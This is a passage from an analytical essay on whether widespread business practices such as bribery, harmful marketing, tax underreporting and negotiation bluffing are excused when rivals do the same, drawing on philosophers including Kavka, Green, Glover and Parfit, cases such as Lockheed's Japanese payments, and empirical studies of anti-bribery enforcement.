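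Lockheed was certainly vulnerable. Time's *Somebody Up There Likes Lockheed* described the initial $130 million order from the airline All Nippon as "sorely needed". It is less clear that losing the order would have ruined the company. The government had already rescued Lockheed once. Time later reported that Lockheed had gone a year without a TriStar order, and the company was still in business.

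The most sympathetic part of Kotchian's defense is his concern for jobs at Lockheed. But All Nippon was going to buy planes from someone, and an order for McDonnell Douglas or Boeing would have provided work for their employees. An impartial comparison can count only the net effect on workers across all three companies, which includes the hardship of people who lose a job at one company before another hires.

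Kotchian indicated that Lockheed's competitors accepted the system and implied that they would have paid if Lockheed hadn't. He was right that the practice was common, since more than 400 American companies later admitted to paying foreign officials a total of over $700 million. But this doesn't show that Boeing or McDonnell Douglas offered bribes for the All Nippon order. If they didn't, Lockheed took the contract from honest competitors, and its payments weren't defensive, even if Kotchian believed they were.

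Kavka's own doubt is about the Japanese public. Exposing the bribes led to the removal of high officials, and he suggests that Lockheed might have achieved something similar by refusing to pay and disclosing the demands early. He leaves open whether the scandal reduced bribery in Japan.

Paying bribes was also dangerous for Lockheed. After the bribes were disclosed, the Japanese government dropped tentative plans to buy $650 million worth of Lockheed's Orion patrol planes, Time reported. Japan later bought Orions, but for a while the bribes had put more business at risk than they had won. GAO's *Lockheed's Commission Payments to Obtain Foreign Sales* (1977) found no evidence that disclosure had hurt the company's foreign sales outside Japan. Kotchian's defense compares a company that pays and survives with one that refuses and fails, but it leaves out the risk that a company that pays will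 be caught.

The payments are hard to justify because, although Lockheed was in real danger, the harm to the Japanese public was serious and the evidence about its two rivals was thin. Kotchian told the Associated Press in 1978 that he would do it again if he were back in those times, but probably not under the standards introduced since. That is at least the answer we should expect from someone who only wanted to keep up with his rivals.

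### Competitors who still keep the rule

Kavka points out that a firm that starts paying bribes to avoid being the victim of free-riders becomes a free-rider itself, because it gains an advantage over competitors that still follow the rule. Those competitors suffer an injustice as well as a loss.

Suppose five companies regularly bid for government work, and two of them pay bribes. The rule against bribery is weakened but still does some good, because officials can't count on a payment from every bidder. If a third company begins to pay, it still benefits from whatever restraint is left, while the two remaining honest firms are put at a greater disadvantage. Like Green, Kavka worries that those two will then start paying too, until the rule no longer benefits anyone. He thinks a firm must weigh its own contribution to that decline before it joins in.

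Some evidence suggests that bribery takes business from firms that comply with the law. Goldman and Zeume (2021), in *Who Benefits from Anti-Corruption Enforcement?*, studied 88 cases in which American authorities punished companies under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the 1977 law against bribing foreign officials. Using accounts from about 420,000 firms in 104 countries outside the OECD, they compared firms in the same country and industry as a punished company with firms elsewhere, before and after the punishment. In the case of Braskem, a Brazilian chemical maker that paid a $960 million fine in 2016, they looked at the 372 other chemical companies in Brazil.

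On average, the unpunished firms' revenue rose by 6.4 percent. The gain came entirely from firms that belonged to larger business groups, while small local firms outside such groups gained little. Foreign-owned firms benefited most, particularly if their parent companies had little exposure to corrupt countries. Goldman and Zeume conclude that enforcement mostly helped firms that do better when bribes matter less. They couldn't observe who had actually refused to pay, so some of the firms that gained may have been bribers who escaped punishment. Even so, one would expect this pattern if bribery had been taking sales from honest competitors.

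Kavka argues that leading companies have a stricter duty to comply because others are more likely to imitate them. If most American businesses report their profits in full, he says, prominent business leaders have a special obligation to keep doing so, or American practice may drift toward the underreporting he describes in Italy. Leading companies are also usually less vulnerable than small ones, so they seldom have a strong case for a defensive violation.

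Lockheed in 1972 was an awkward exception, a leading company that was also close to failure. Kavka's view seems to demand most of such a company just when it has most to lose. This may look unfair to its employees, but Kavka gives their jobs as much weight as anyone else's. The demand is greater because a violation by a prominent company does more damage to the rule.

### How large a loss counts

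Hobbes wrote of certain ruin, but Kavka is less strict, or at least less consistent. He mentions destruction in some places, but elsewhere considers whether a firm can still "generate healthy profits". He also says defensive violations are permissible especially when vital interests are at stake, which suggests they may sometimes be permissible when less is at stake. The difference matters because almost any company can show that it would lose something by being honest.

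A firm that earns 6 percent instead of 9 does not face ruin, and lower profit alone is a poor reason for harming other people. The loss falls mainly on shareholders, who accepted the risk of a bad year when they bought their shares.

Lost market share is harder to judge. A firm has no right to its customers, and a competitor usually gains what it loses. But a smaller firm may have to lay people off, and in some industries falling sales raise the cost of each unit until the firm can't compete at all. A manager who fears this should be able to say how much business the firm would lose, how soon the loss would threaten its survival, and what it could do in the meantime. Otherwise the manager hasn't shown that falling behind would ruin the firm.

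A firm has the strongest case for doing as its rivals do when it would otherwise collapse. Even then, the harm of its collapse has to outweigh the harm the practice does to others, which it wouldn't in a case like that of infant formula.

The law on foreign bribery instead distinguishes threats of physical harm from economic pressure. The Senate report on the FCPA gives the example of a payment to keep an oil rig from being dynamited, which wouldn't count as corrupt. As FCPAméricas explains, the government's guide to the law extends this reasoning to payments made under imminent threat of physical harm, but not to "mere economic coercion". If an official demands money as the price of a contract, the payment is still a bribe because the company can refuse. In a 2022 opinion discussed by the Washington Legal Foundation (2022), the Justice Department accepted that a payment to avert imminent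 harm to an employee wasn't corrupt.

On this approach the widget maker has no defense, even if his company will fail. Prosecutors have a practical reason to be strict, since they can't investigate every company's claim that it was about to go under. A moral judgment can consider more of the circumstances. Still, losing what one has is different from failing to get something more. The owner of the oil rig would lose his rig, while a company that refuses to pay for a new contract is usually no worse off than before. The widget maker is closer to the rig owner than most bidders are, because he already had an agreement and had made plans based on it.

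Griffiths and Crisp defend payment in cases where the firm would almost certainly survive refusing. In one case, Griffiths's consulting firm was close to winning a two-year project for ten or twelve consultants at a multinational's local subsidiary. Someone at the client told his account manager that the firm would get the contract if it paid a $50,000 fee, for which a "market development" company would supply a legal invoice. The firm had no policy on such requests, and Griffiths was 10,000 miles from head office with nobody he felt he could call.

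The project mattered to him because it was large and visible in a slow market, and consultants' jobs were again at stake. These reasons are serious, but the payment isn't a defensive violation in Kavka's sense, because nothing in the case suggests that a rival had offered a bribe. The firm's better argument is that it had produced the best proposal and was paying to get what it had already won, which resembles giving in to extortion more than matching a competitor.

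But it can be doubtful whether a firm has won a contract fairly. Before the tender for the recycling center, there was an unwritten understanding that Griffiths's firm, which had helped with the plan, would be in a strong position to win. Other bidders might have had grounds for complaint before anybody mentioned a bribe.

The joint bid to the state-owned bank suggests that refusing can do a firm less harm than managers fear. Griffiths declined to share the cost of the payment, because his firm would have expelled any partner caught doing such a thing. The joint venture won the contract anyway. Griffiths never asked whether the other company had paid, and he and Crisp judge his decisions morally acceptable. This seems too lenient, because he had good reason to suspect a bribe and his firm took its share of the work.

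### What refusing has cost firms

Companies that bribe seldom publish the results, so economists study the cost of refusing indirectly. Zeume (2016), in *Bribes and Firm Value*, used the UK Bribery Act, which exposed companies to unlimited fines. The press hadn't covered the draft before the government put it forward on March 25, 2009, so Zeume could compare how different companies' share prices reacted to the news. He measured each firm's exposure to corruption by where its subsidiaries were, and his sample contained 1,097 British firms and 9,457 others.

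British firms with one standard deviation more exposure had returns about 0.7 percent lower than otherwise expected, a loss of $12.9 million for such a firm. A firm with six subsidiaries in Britain and one in Russia has about one standard deviation more exposure than a firm with all seven in Britain. Competitors not subject to the law gained about 0.5 percent. In the following years, British firms' revenues in countries outside the OECD grew 12 percentage points more slowly than those of foreign firms.

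The complaint that honest firms lose business to less scrupulous rivals is partly true, but the losses are far from ruinous. In a 2013 version of the paper, Zeume estimated that even a firm operating only in the most corrupt regions lost 6.2 percent of its value compared with one operating only in the least corrupt. He thinks his estimates are probably conservative, and a few firms may have lost much more than the average. Still, a company would have to be very unusual to collapse for this reason.

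Healy and Serafeim (2012), in *Causes and Consequences of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts*, reached a similar result with a different method. They compared ratings of the anticorruption policies of 480 of the world's largest companies with the companies' sales over three years. In more corrupt markets, firms with weak policies increased their sales faster than firms with strong ones. After allowing for differences in less corrupt markets, the advantage was between 12.3 and 15.9 percent. But the firms with weak policies became less profitable as they grew there, and the net effect on company value was close to zero. The ratings covered only what companies disclosed in a single year, and firms with strong policies may differ from the rest in other ways, so the study can't prove that honesty caused the slower growth.

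A more recent test came in February 2025, when President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in new FCPA investigations and enforcement actions, arguing that the law put American companies at a disadvantage. Crippa and colleagues compared 261 companies that had faced FCPA investigations or penalties with 236 similar multinationals that never had. On the day of the order, the first group's shares rose 0.69 percentage points more than expected from market trends, which added about $39 billion to their combined value. The researchers found no effect on the second group's shares.

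Crippa and colleagues reason that if the law had burdened all companies operating abroad, investors should have bid up the shares of both groups. This is good evidence against the president's argument, but it doesn't show that honest companies lose nothing to bribers. Investors may have expected the clean firms to stay clean, in which case a pause in enforcement would do little for them and might even hurt them. Axios' *Who benefits from the White House pause on fighting corruption* (2025) warned that law-abiding companies could find it harder to win government contracts, although their share prices that day did not reflect this concern.

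Zeume cites a study of 166 prosecuted cases in which each dollar of bribes brought in $11 of contract value on average, but also survey data from Uganda in which firms that paid bribes grew more slowly. U4, an anti-corruption research center, calls the evidence on how bribery affects individual firms contested, but notes that the costs may outweigh the benefits in the long run because firms known to pay face further demands.

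Most of the studies that estimate the cost of refusing cover large or publicly listed companies. We can learn little from them about a small importer with one shipment at the port, like the one in Green's customs case, whose claim that refusal would ruin him may well be true. A large company that makes the same claim should face a heavy burden of proof, because the companies in these studies that refused typically grew more slowly in some markets, which is a real loss but well short of the ruin Hobbes had in mind.

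Enforcement can also make it easier for a firm to refuse a bribe. NYU's *Implications of Pausing FCPA Enforcement* (2025) reports the argument that the FCPA gives firms a credible way to "just say no". An official has less reason to hold out for a bribe if he knows the company can't pay. A strict internal rule may have some of the same effect, as it did when Griffiths refused to make the payment to the state-owned bank.

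### A firm that chose the danger

Lockheed needed to sell TriStars in Japan because it had decided to build them. Many companies that say they have no choice had earlier chosen to enter the market, often knowing how business worked there. This raises the question of whether they can still use the threat of ruin as a defense.

Criminal law sometimes, but not always, denies a defense to people who helped create their own predicament. Under the New York State Senate's *Duress* statute, someone who gives in to a threat of force can't claim duress if he intentionally or recklessly put himself where such a threat was probable. A person who joins a violent gang, for instance, may have trouble pleading that the gang forced him to commit a robbery. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced American criminal law, also denies the duress defense to someone who recklessly exposed himself to coercion.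 But according to a commentary on vLex, the Code's separate defense for choosing the lesser evil is sometimes available even to a person who recklessly caused the emergency.

That combination makes sense for business too. If a company's collapse would really be worse for everyone than one more payment, that remains true however foolish the company was to enter the market. Its employees may have had no say in that decision, and their interests count as much as they would if the company had done nothing to cause the danger. But the managers are still answerable for putting the company in danger, and they can't use the danger to excuse that.

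What the firm knew when it entered the market matters. The widget maker signed his contract with an honest government and had no reason to expect a demand for bribes. A company that enters a market knowing that everyone pays bribes, and intending to pay them too, is trying to gain business it never had, so its first bribes are hard to describe as defensive. If it later depends on that market for most of its revenue, refusing to pay may threaten its survival, but only because it built its business on bribes it had no permission to pay.

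Allowing such a company the same defense as the widget maker would also reward recklessness. A firm could borrow heavily, invest everything in a corrupt market and then cite its debts as the reason it had to pay bribes. Its defense would be stronger the more it had risked. A company that foresees the danger should therefore decide before it enters the market what it will do if its rivals break the rules, and keep enough money in reserve to leave.

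## Does it matter that refusing would change nothing?

A company that could easily survive losing a contract may still argue that turning it down would not help the people the practice hurts. Applying the futility test means checking whether refusing would in fact leave the practice and its harm unchanged.

Managers who argue that refusing would change nothing tend not to distinguish three claims. The first is that their refusal won't stop the others. This is usually true, but it doesn't show that refusing is futile. A factory that stops dumping waste in a river keeps its own waste out of the water, even if every other factory carries on. To show that refusing is futile, the manager also needs the second claim, the replacement claim, which is that someone else will take the firm's place and do the same thing. The third claim is that the replacement will do more harm, so refusing would make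 things worse.

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the Canadian company Talisman was a minority partner in an oil venture in Sudan, whose government spent the revenue on a civil war. After heavy pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold its stake to an Indian company. The new owner was less responsive to campaigners, so all three claims may well have been true of Talisman. But a firm that sells its business has some say over who replaces it. It can turn down a careless buyer or accept a lower price from a better one.

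Replacement is most likely when there is a fixed number of places to fill. Kavka's widget maker wants a single order, and if he withdraws, a foreign rival will take it and pay the bribe. But when an importer refuses to pay a customs official, nobody else pays that bribe for him. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls replacement "pre-emption" and gives the example of climate schemes under which firms need permits for the carbon they emit. If a household buys less from these firms, they need fewer permits, and other firms buy the spare ones and emit the carbon instead.

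### Baier and Glover on pointless sacrifices

Kurt Baier gave the simplest argument for going along with the others. Green quotes him in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* as writing that "the only reason to refrain is to avert the evil consequences". On his view, if refraining would not avert them, nobody is obliged to make that sacrifice.

This is convincing when the damage has a limit. Once hundreds of people have worn a lawn down to mud, someone who walks around it saves no grass. But Baier also held that people must refrain if the morality, custom or law of their group already forbids the conduct, so his permission does not extend to a manager whose own country prohibits the bribes he pays.

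Most harm in business also grows with each firm that joins in. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) has an example of how people overlook this. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover proposes a "principle of divisibility", under which, if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each counts as a hundredth of that harm. The factory that slightly raises the risk of illness for a million people is much like the bandits.

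The principle doesn't rebut a bandit's claim that somebody else is waiting to take his place. Glover's main example of that claim is a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that another scientist will do it if he doesn't. Glover defends a consequentialist view, so he can't simply reply that the work is wrong. He replies that the scientist hasn't compared all the consequences of taking the job with those of refusing it.

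If he refuses, he can look for more useful research, which the other applicant might not have done. His refusal may also make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues who know him. He can then campaign against the work, whereas people would probably think him a hypocrite if he campaigned while doing it. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubts that a person can easily confine such a habit to one part of his life.

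Similar effects arise in business. A firm that gives up a harmful product can put its engineers to work on something else, and its refusal may encourage people at other companies who already have doubts. Green allows a firm to follow a practice while lobbying against it, but the hypocrisy is a drawback, because legislators may not take the firm's testimony very seriously.

Glover pays particular attention to what he calls spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others do it. A small party that wins few votes looks hopeless, so even fewer people vote for it next time. An industry's standards can decline in the same way, especially when a leading firm abandons them, as Kavka warned. It is usually hard to tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, so a manager who sees no sign of one yet still can't safely ignore the possibility.

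Glover admits that these replies don't always succeed. If the scientist is obscure, with a large family to support and little chance of other work, the consequences may favor taking the job. Green objects that Glover counts only the actual effects of an act and neglects what the act would encourage if it were a public rule.

### What one withdrawal does

Suppose one firm's products cause 200 injuries a year. The firm withdraws, and its rivals pick up 90 percent of its sales. If their products are equally dangerous, those sales now cause 180 injuries a year. A manager who said that rivals would take the firm's place would be right about most of its sales, but the withdrawal would still prevent 20 injuries a year.

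Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the rivals will follow, and that this would prevent 300 more injuries. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, sets out the usual method for such cases, which is to multiply each possible effect by its probability and add up the results. A 10 percent chance of preventing 300 injuries counts as 30, which brings the expected total to 50, so most of the expected benefit now comes from something that probably won't happen.

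Now suppose the rivals' products cause 15 percent more injuries per sale. The 180 injuries become 207, so withdrawing alone adds 7 injuries a year instead of preventing 20.

| Rivals' products | Chance that rivals follow | Effect of withdrawing on expected injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Equally harmful | None | 20 fewer |
| Equally harmful | 10% | 50 fewer |
| 15% more harmful | None | 7 more |
| 15% more harmful | 10% | 23 fewer |

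The argument for staying succeeds only in the third case, and it depends on small differences that a manager would struggle to measure. If no rivals follow, withdrawing does harm when their products are more than about 11 percent worse. But even if they are 15 percent worse, a chance of just over 2 percent that rivals follow is enough to make withdrawing beneficial.

A manager who knows about his own rivals shouldn't rely on an industry average to estimate the chance that they would follow him. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes a similar caution by the philosopher Mark Budolfson about whether one person's purchases affect production. Someone who knows how much slack there is in a supply chain may be confident that one purchase won't change the outcome, regardless of the averages. If the rivals have just built factories for the dangerous product, the chance that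 they will abandon it may be close to zero. Venkatesh points out that if replacement is certain and complete, calculating probabilities can't help, because the expected difference is zero.

Even if withdrawing from a market would increase harm, it doesn't follow that the firm should carry on as before, because it could stay and sell something safer. Suppose its product causes 200 injuries, and making it half as dangerous raises the price and loses the firm half its customers. The customers who stay now suffer 50 injuries instead of 100. Rivals pick up 90 percent of those who leave and, with products 15 percent more harmful than the firm's original, cause about 104 injuries. The total falls to about 154, a far better result than withdrawing would produce, even though the rivals' products are worse and no rival makes the same change. The replacement claim is mainly an argument against leaving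 a market, but firms often use it as an argument against changing how they behave in one.

Even if withdrawing would prevent 20 injuries, the firm is not automatically obliged to do it. It may have to dismiss hundreds of people, and an impartial person might let it stay if the injuries are bruises. But it is very hard to see how the jobs could outweigh 20 deaths.

### Marketing beer

Green considers a brewer whose beer promotions contribute to harmful drinking. The brewer can say that if it gave them up, less responsible competitors would win over its customers and do more damage. If this is true, the brewer meets Green's fifth condition, that refusing would unavoidably leave other people worse off. But Green wants the brewer to prove the claim beyond reasonable doubt, because we can expect everyone who takes part in a harmful practice to make it.

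A company has a good reason to keep selling if its rivals would do more harm with its customers. But if five brewers all give this reason, at least one of them is wrong, because the most harmful brewer's customers would move to less harmful companies if it stopped selling. Each brewer has a financial incentive to believe that it isn't the most harmful one.

Green's comparison with the Jewish councils also supports a strict standard. The comparison concerns only the form of the argument, since council members acted under murderous coercion that no brewer faces. But if they could be mistaken about whether refusing would change anything, when the lives of their own communities depended on it, a company that profits from believing that refusal is futile needs strong evidence for that belief.

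Other people may also be too ready to accept the claim. *If not me, then who?* (2024), a psychology paper, presents a model in which observers hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. The model describes how people judge responsibility, not whether the act was permissible, but a brewer that stresses how easily others could replace it may well find a sympathetic audience.

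The brewer's claim also depends on what its promotions do. If they only persuade people who already drink heavily to change brands, rivals would probably win those customers back, but then the promotions do little harm. If they get people to drink who otherwise wouldn't, the harm is greater, but it is less obvious that a rival would cause it instead. A rival would have to find those people and spend money persuading them. Sponsoring a student festival comes closest to a real case of replacement, because the festival would probably sign up another brewer. Even then, the brewer would have to show that the other sponsor would behave worse.

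A standard this strict will sometimes produce worse results than acting on a good estimate, because certainty is rarely available in markets. Suppose a brewer has good evidence of an 80 percent chance that its replacement would do more harm. It can't prove this beyond reasonable doubt, so the fifth condition gives it no reason to stay, even though leaving would probably do more harm than staying. Someone who cares only about consequences would act on the estimate and stay.

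Green's standard is still sensible for a company that judges its own case. It would be too strict for a public health agency, which has nothing to gain from the brewer's sales and could reasonably act on an 80 percent chance. A brewer that believes its claim could therefore give its evidence to such an agency and let it decide.

### Refusing to take part

Some people think taking part in a wrong matters even when it makes no difference. Glover observes that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer, yet few of us would accept this as a defense from the person who took the job. He names the underlying idea after the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can refuse to take part in a lie, even if the lie comes into the world and rules it without his help.

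On this view, the firm in the numerical example can't say it is responsible for only 20 injuries. Its products injure 200 people, and each of them can complain about what the firm did to her, even if a rival would have injured someone else. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) makes a related point about careers. The organization, which advises people on how to do good through their work, had promoted the idea that someone else would fill a job if you didn't. It warns that people misuse this idea to ignore the direct harm a job does, when the idea shows only that their true impact is smaller than it looks.

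Glover objects that the Solzhenitsyn principle lets people keep their hands clean even when others will probably suffer as a result. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire, whose one good deed was to give a beggar an onion. An angel holds out the onion to pull her out, and other sinners catch hold of her. She kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks. Glover thinks that someone who lets people die to protect his own integrity is similarly too possessive about his virtue. Glover adds that we may admire this person's character and still think he made the wrong decision.

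This objection is strongest when the replacement would do more harm. If a rival would do exactly the same harm, refusing leaves outsiders no worse off. The firm's owners and employees bear the loss, so the owners can hardly be accused of keeping their hands clean by making other people worse off. But if withdrawing adds 7 injuries, the firm has to explain to those 7 people why its clean record mattered more than their safety. It is plausible that a firm may still refuse when the difference is small, since it doesn't have to do harm itself whenever someone else would do slightly more. Refusing becomes much harder to defend when the difference is large.

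### When every firm reasons this way

Suppose the industry consists of five firms that each cause 200 injuries a year, and each calculates that withdrawing alone would prevent only 20. Each decides that 20 is too few to justify the loss, so the industry goes on injuring 1,000 people a year. If all five withdrew and no newcomer replaced them, nobody would be hurt. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls this the problem of collective impact, where enough people making a choice could prevent serious harm but no single person's choice seems to make a difference.

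The clothing industry has this structure, according to an analysis by Iris Marion Young that Venkatesh discusses. A manufacturer that treated its workers better would lose orders to a harsher rival, and a multinational that paid its manufacturers more would lose sales. Each company can truthfully say that acting alone would not make the workers better off.

Derek Parfit once thought we should judge people by what they do as a group. He imagined torturers who each add an undetectable amount to the pain of many victims, and concluded, as the New Statesman quotes him, that "we must appeal to what the torturers together do". He withdrew this claim in his 1988 draft, where he held instead that each person can act rightly, given what the others do, while together they act wrongly because they could have done better.

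Parfit compares outcomes to a landscape in which higher ground is better. If equally harmful rivals would fully replace any firm that refused, the firms are in a flat valley, and no firm can improve the outcome by refusing alone. If the replacements would be more harmful, the firms are on a low peak, and a firm that refuses alone makes the outcome worse, although a higher peak exists. Parfit also holds that only individuals can deserve blame, so a group of blameless people can't deserve it. An industry could then injure 1,000 people a year without anyone being to blame, which is hard to accept.

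*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) argues that one person's inability to prevent a harm by refusing to take part is a problem only in some cases. If everyone else is determined to cause the harm whatever he does, there is no point in his trying to cooperate with them, and the fault is theirs. One decent firm among four ruthless ones is in this position. The problem arises when people who all follow the same moral theory correctly still produce the harm together. This is the case with five firms that would each gladly stop if the others did, and none of them can blame the rest.

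Asking "What if everyone did that?" won't solve the problem. A firm that ignores how its rivals will behave may do damage. In Glover's example, a country that disarms without considering how its enemies will react may be destroyed. But a firm's own reasoning also affects how its rivals behave. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about companies that might mistreat computer emulations of human brains for fear of falling behind. If every company acts on that fear, together they create the race each of them feared. AI developers who say that pausing alone would make the world less safe face a similar question about how much they contribute to the race.

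Firms can usually talk to each other, or at least to a regulator, so they have more choices than stopping alone and carrying on. Each of the five could publicly offer to stop if the other four did, or ask for a law that binds them all. A firm that makes such an offer loses little if the others refuse, and it gets some evidence about whether they would stop too. Until a firm has tried this, it doesn't know that it is powerless to change the harm, even though it may know that stopping alone would achieve little.

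## Does it matter whether the practice is publicly known?

A firm that offers to stop if its rivals do has to admit what it is doing now. Siemens and Lockheed couldn't have made such an offer without exposing themselves, because they paid their bribes in secret. Other common practices are open, or at least everyone in the trade knows about them.

When everyone knows how haggling works, an inflated opening price deceives nobody. A manager can also check a firm's reasons with the publicity test, by asking whether the conduct would still be defensible, and its effects no worse, if everyone knew of it. The test can be applied to secret practices as well as open ones.

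### A tax return that nobody believes

Kavka takes a case about corporate taxes in Italy from an article by Arthur Kelley, the president of an American steel company. The law required companies to report their true profits, but they all reported 30 to 70 percent less, and the tax authorities treated the reported figure as an opening bid. The general manager of an American bank's Italian subsidiary refused to understate its profits, so the bank paid more than its fair share of tax. Kavka thinks that we may admire this manager, but that he surely had no moral duty to report honestly.

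Suppose a tax inspector assumes that companies report half of what they earn. If a company earned 10 million and reports 5 million, he correctly concludes that it earned 10 million. If another company also earned 10 million but reports all of it, he concludes that it earned 20 million. Only the accurate report misleads him, so it is hard to accuse the first company of deceiving him.

But the range Kavka gives is wide. An inspector who sees reported earnings of 5 million can't tell whether the company earned about 7 million and hid 30 percent, or earned nearly 17 million and hid 70 percent. Even though everyone knows the returns are too low, a company that hid 70 percent and hopes he will guess 30 is deceiving him in the ordinary sense.

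Kavka counts the low returns as defensive violations. But if common practice can help determine which rule is in force, as Holley suggests, the rule in Italy was apparently to start low and negotiate. Lovett (2025), in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, gives a simpler example. Londoners queue when a bus is too full to take everyone, so it is wrong to push ahead there. In Rome people don't queue and the quickest get on, so a Roman who boards before someone who arrived earlier hasn't jumped a queue.

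Taxes differ from buses in that the bargaining affects people who have no part in it. An employee whose tax is taken directly from her wages can't open by reporting half her salary. If companies negotiate their bills down, she may have to pay more or put up with worse public services, however well the company and the inspector understand each other. So the convention may answer a charge of lying but not one of unfairness. Kavka's verdict still seems right for the bank. Its manager could have reported a figure low enough to produce the correct bill, but the convention gave him no good reason to aim for the smallest bill he could get.

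### Carr's poker table

Albert Carr, an economist and consultant, made a similar argument about business in general in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (*Harvard Business Review*, January 1968). Carr argued that business has the impersonal character of a game, and that the ethics of games differ from those of religion. "No one expects poker to be played on the ethical principles preached in churches," he wrote (quoted in Lee, *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). A bluff at the poker table doesn't reflect on the player's morals, and Carr thought the same of most bluffing in business. In his view, the law sets the rules of this game, and a manager who obeys the law has met all his moral obligations at work.

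Carr used "bluffing" broadly. In a passage quoted by Vested, a business website, it covers "conscious misstatements, concealment of pertinent facts, or exaggeration", and its targets include customers, dealers, labor unions and government officials. Carr believed that an executive who never bluffed would be at a "heavy disadvantage". A heavy disadvantage is well short of ruin, so he can't justify bluffing as self-preservation. He has to argue that it wrongs nobody because it is part of the game.

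Poker supports that claim because the players know that bluffing is allowed, choose to play and can leave between hands. They also bear most of their losses themselves. Carr's critics deny that these conditions hold for the people businesses deal with.

Many customers don't know they are in a game. Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, points to the British customers who bought payment protection insurance that sellers had misrepresented, and to the investors who trusted Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. Even professionals ask questions hoping for a true answer. Sherwood describes a simulation in which 96 MBA students represented a vehicle maker that was buying aluminum hoods from a supplier. The students knew the part would be obsolete in three years, which made the contract worth less to the supplier. When the supplier's representatives asked how long the contract was likely to last, 2 percent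 of the students told the truth, 43 percent concealed it and 55 percent lied. Lying was common among these students, but the representatives would have had little reason to ask if everybody took the answers for bluffs.

People who do expect lies haven't necessarily agreed to them. Sherwood borrows an example from the philosopher Gil Hersch: someone whose daily commute requires living in a high-crime neighborhood may well expect to be mugged one day, but hasn't consented to it. Likewise, a purchasing manager who negotiates because it is her job, or a family that has to rent a home from somebody, may expect lies without consenting to them. Sherwood makes a partial exception for the tourist bazaar, where everyone expects sellers to lie and nobody needs what they sell. He thinks tourists who choose to bargain there do consent, if grudgingly.

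Bluffing can also affect people outside the negotiation. In Sherwood's main example, a salesman called Zach is selling a pharmaceutical packaging machine to a regular customer, Abe. Zach says that other customers are interested and that his boss won't allow a discount. In fact, nobody else has asked about the machine, and his boss is desperate to place one at almost any price. If Abe's company pays more as a result, it will probably charge patients and public health systems more for its drugs. Those patients and health systems can't have consented to Zach's bluff, because they never heard it.

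Sherwood also imagines Zach and Abe putting their supposed agreement into words. Zach would have to add that everything he had just said might or might not be true, and Abe would stop listening and ask for a price. Zach's lies help him only if Abe at least half believes them, so he can't be relying on a shared understanding that they are worthless.

This argument works against Zach but proves less than Sherwood thinks. Alan Strudler, whom Sherwood is answering, holds that a false statement in a negotiation can still signal how strongly someone feels about a price. Nobody believed the Italian tax returns, but they still had some use because inspectors knew roughly how to adjust them. A buyer can similarly treat "my boss won't allow a discount" as an opening position. But Abe can't adjust a claim about other customers, because they either exist or they don't.

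The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers draw a line in about the same place. Sherwood explains that they exempt statements about the value of what is being sold and about the settlement a party would accept, though Sherwood thinks such lies are still wrong. Because the exemption is published and lawyers on both sides can read it, a price negotiation between two lawyers is probably the closest business comes to Carr's poker game. The exemption does not excuse someone who misleads an ordinary customer about a car's brakes.

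*Of Dice and Men*, a critique of Carr's analogy, adds that he moves from games in general to poker as if they were the same. Only some games involve bluffing, and sprinting, for example, does not. Even if business is a game, Carr still has to show that it is one in which players may deceive each other. The critique also argues that he confuses business as a whole with business as one player sees it. A player wants to know which moves will win, but people deciding whether to have the game at all will ask what good it does them.

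### Could the firm state its rule openly?

In *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, Green sets the condition that joining in must not encourage others to do the same. As part of this condition, a manager must judge the effects of his conduct as if everyone knew about it, even if nobody ever will. This can seem odd, since a secret payment gives others no example to follow.

Suppose fifty importers each pay a customs official in secret, and each tells himself that nobody will copy a payment nobody hears about. They are all correct, but the official still collects fifty payments and learns that he can make money by holding up every shipment. Each importer used the same excuse without needing to know about the others. If each had to judge his payment as though it were public, he couldn't treat it as a private exception and would have to ask what happens when everyone in his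 position feels free to pay.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant held that an action affecting the rights of others is unjust if the principle behind it can't be made public. If I have to hide my plan because everyone would resist it, he thought, they would resist because it threatens them with an injustice. John Rawls likewise wanted people to choose principles of justice on the understanding that everyone would know them.

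Consequentialists have reason to doubt this. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it can be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to do openly. If a company's engineer is kidnapped, secretly paying the ransom may save her life and do little harm. But if the company announced that it always paid, kidnappers would target the rest of its staff. Green seems to require the company to count the kidnappings that publicity would cause, even though secrecy would prevent them.

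Secrecy does less to prevent further demands in such cases than it appears to, though. The kidnappers know that the company paid, and they are the people most likely to try again. Similarly, a firm can hide a bribe from the public, the courts and its honest competitors, but not from the corrupt official who will decide whether to ask for another.

The test also doesn't rule out every payment that might encourage more demands. American law openly allows a company to pay to avert an imminent threat of physical harm, even though people who make threats can learn that such payments are legal. Lawmakers can accept some encouragement of extortion to prevent people from getting hurt.

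The publicity requirement applies to a firm's rule, so the firm may still keep many details secret. A company can say publicly that it doesn't disclose its lowest price or its product designs, and a tax office can announce that it makes surprise inspections, without undermining either practice. But a firm can't announce that it pays officials when its rivals do and records the payments as consulting fees, because the false records are useful only while the auditors believe them. When a firm publishes its rule, as AI developers do with their safety frameworks, rivals and regulators can at least respond to it.

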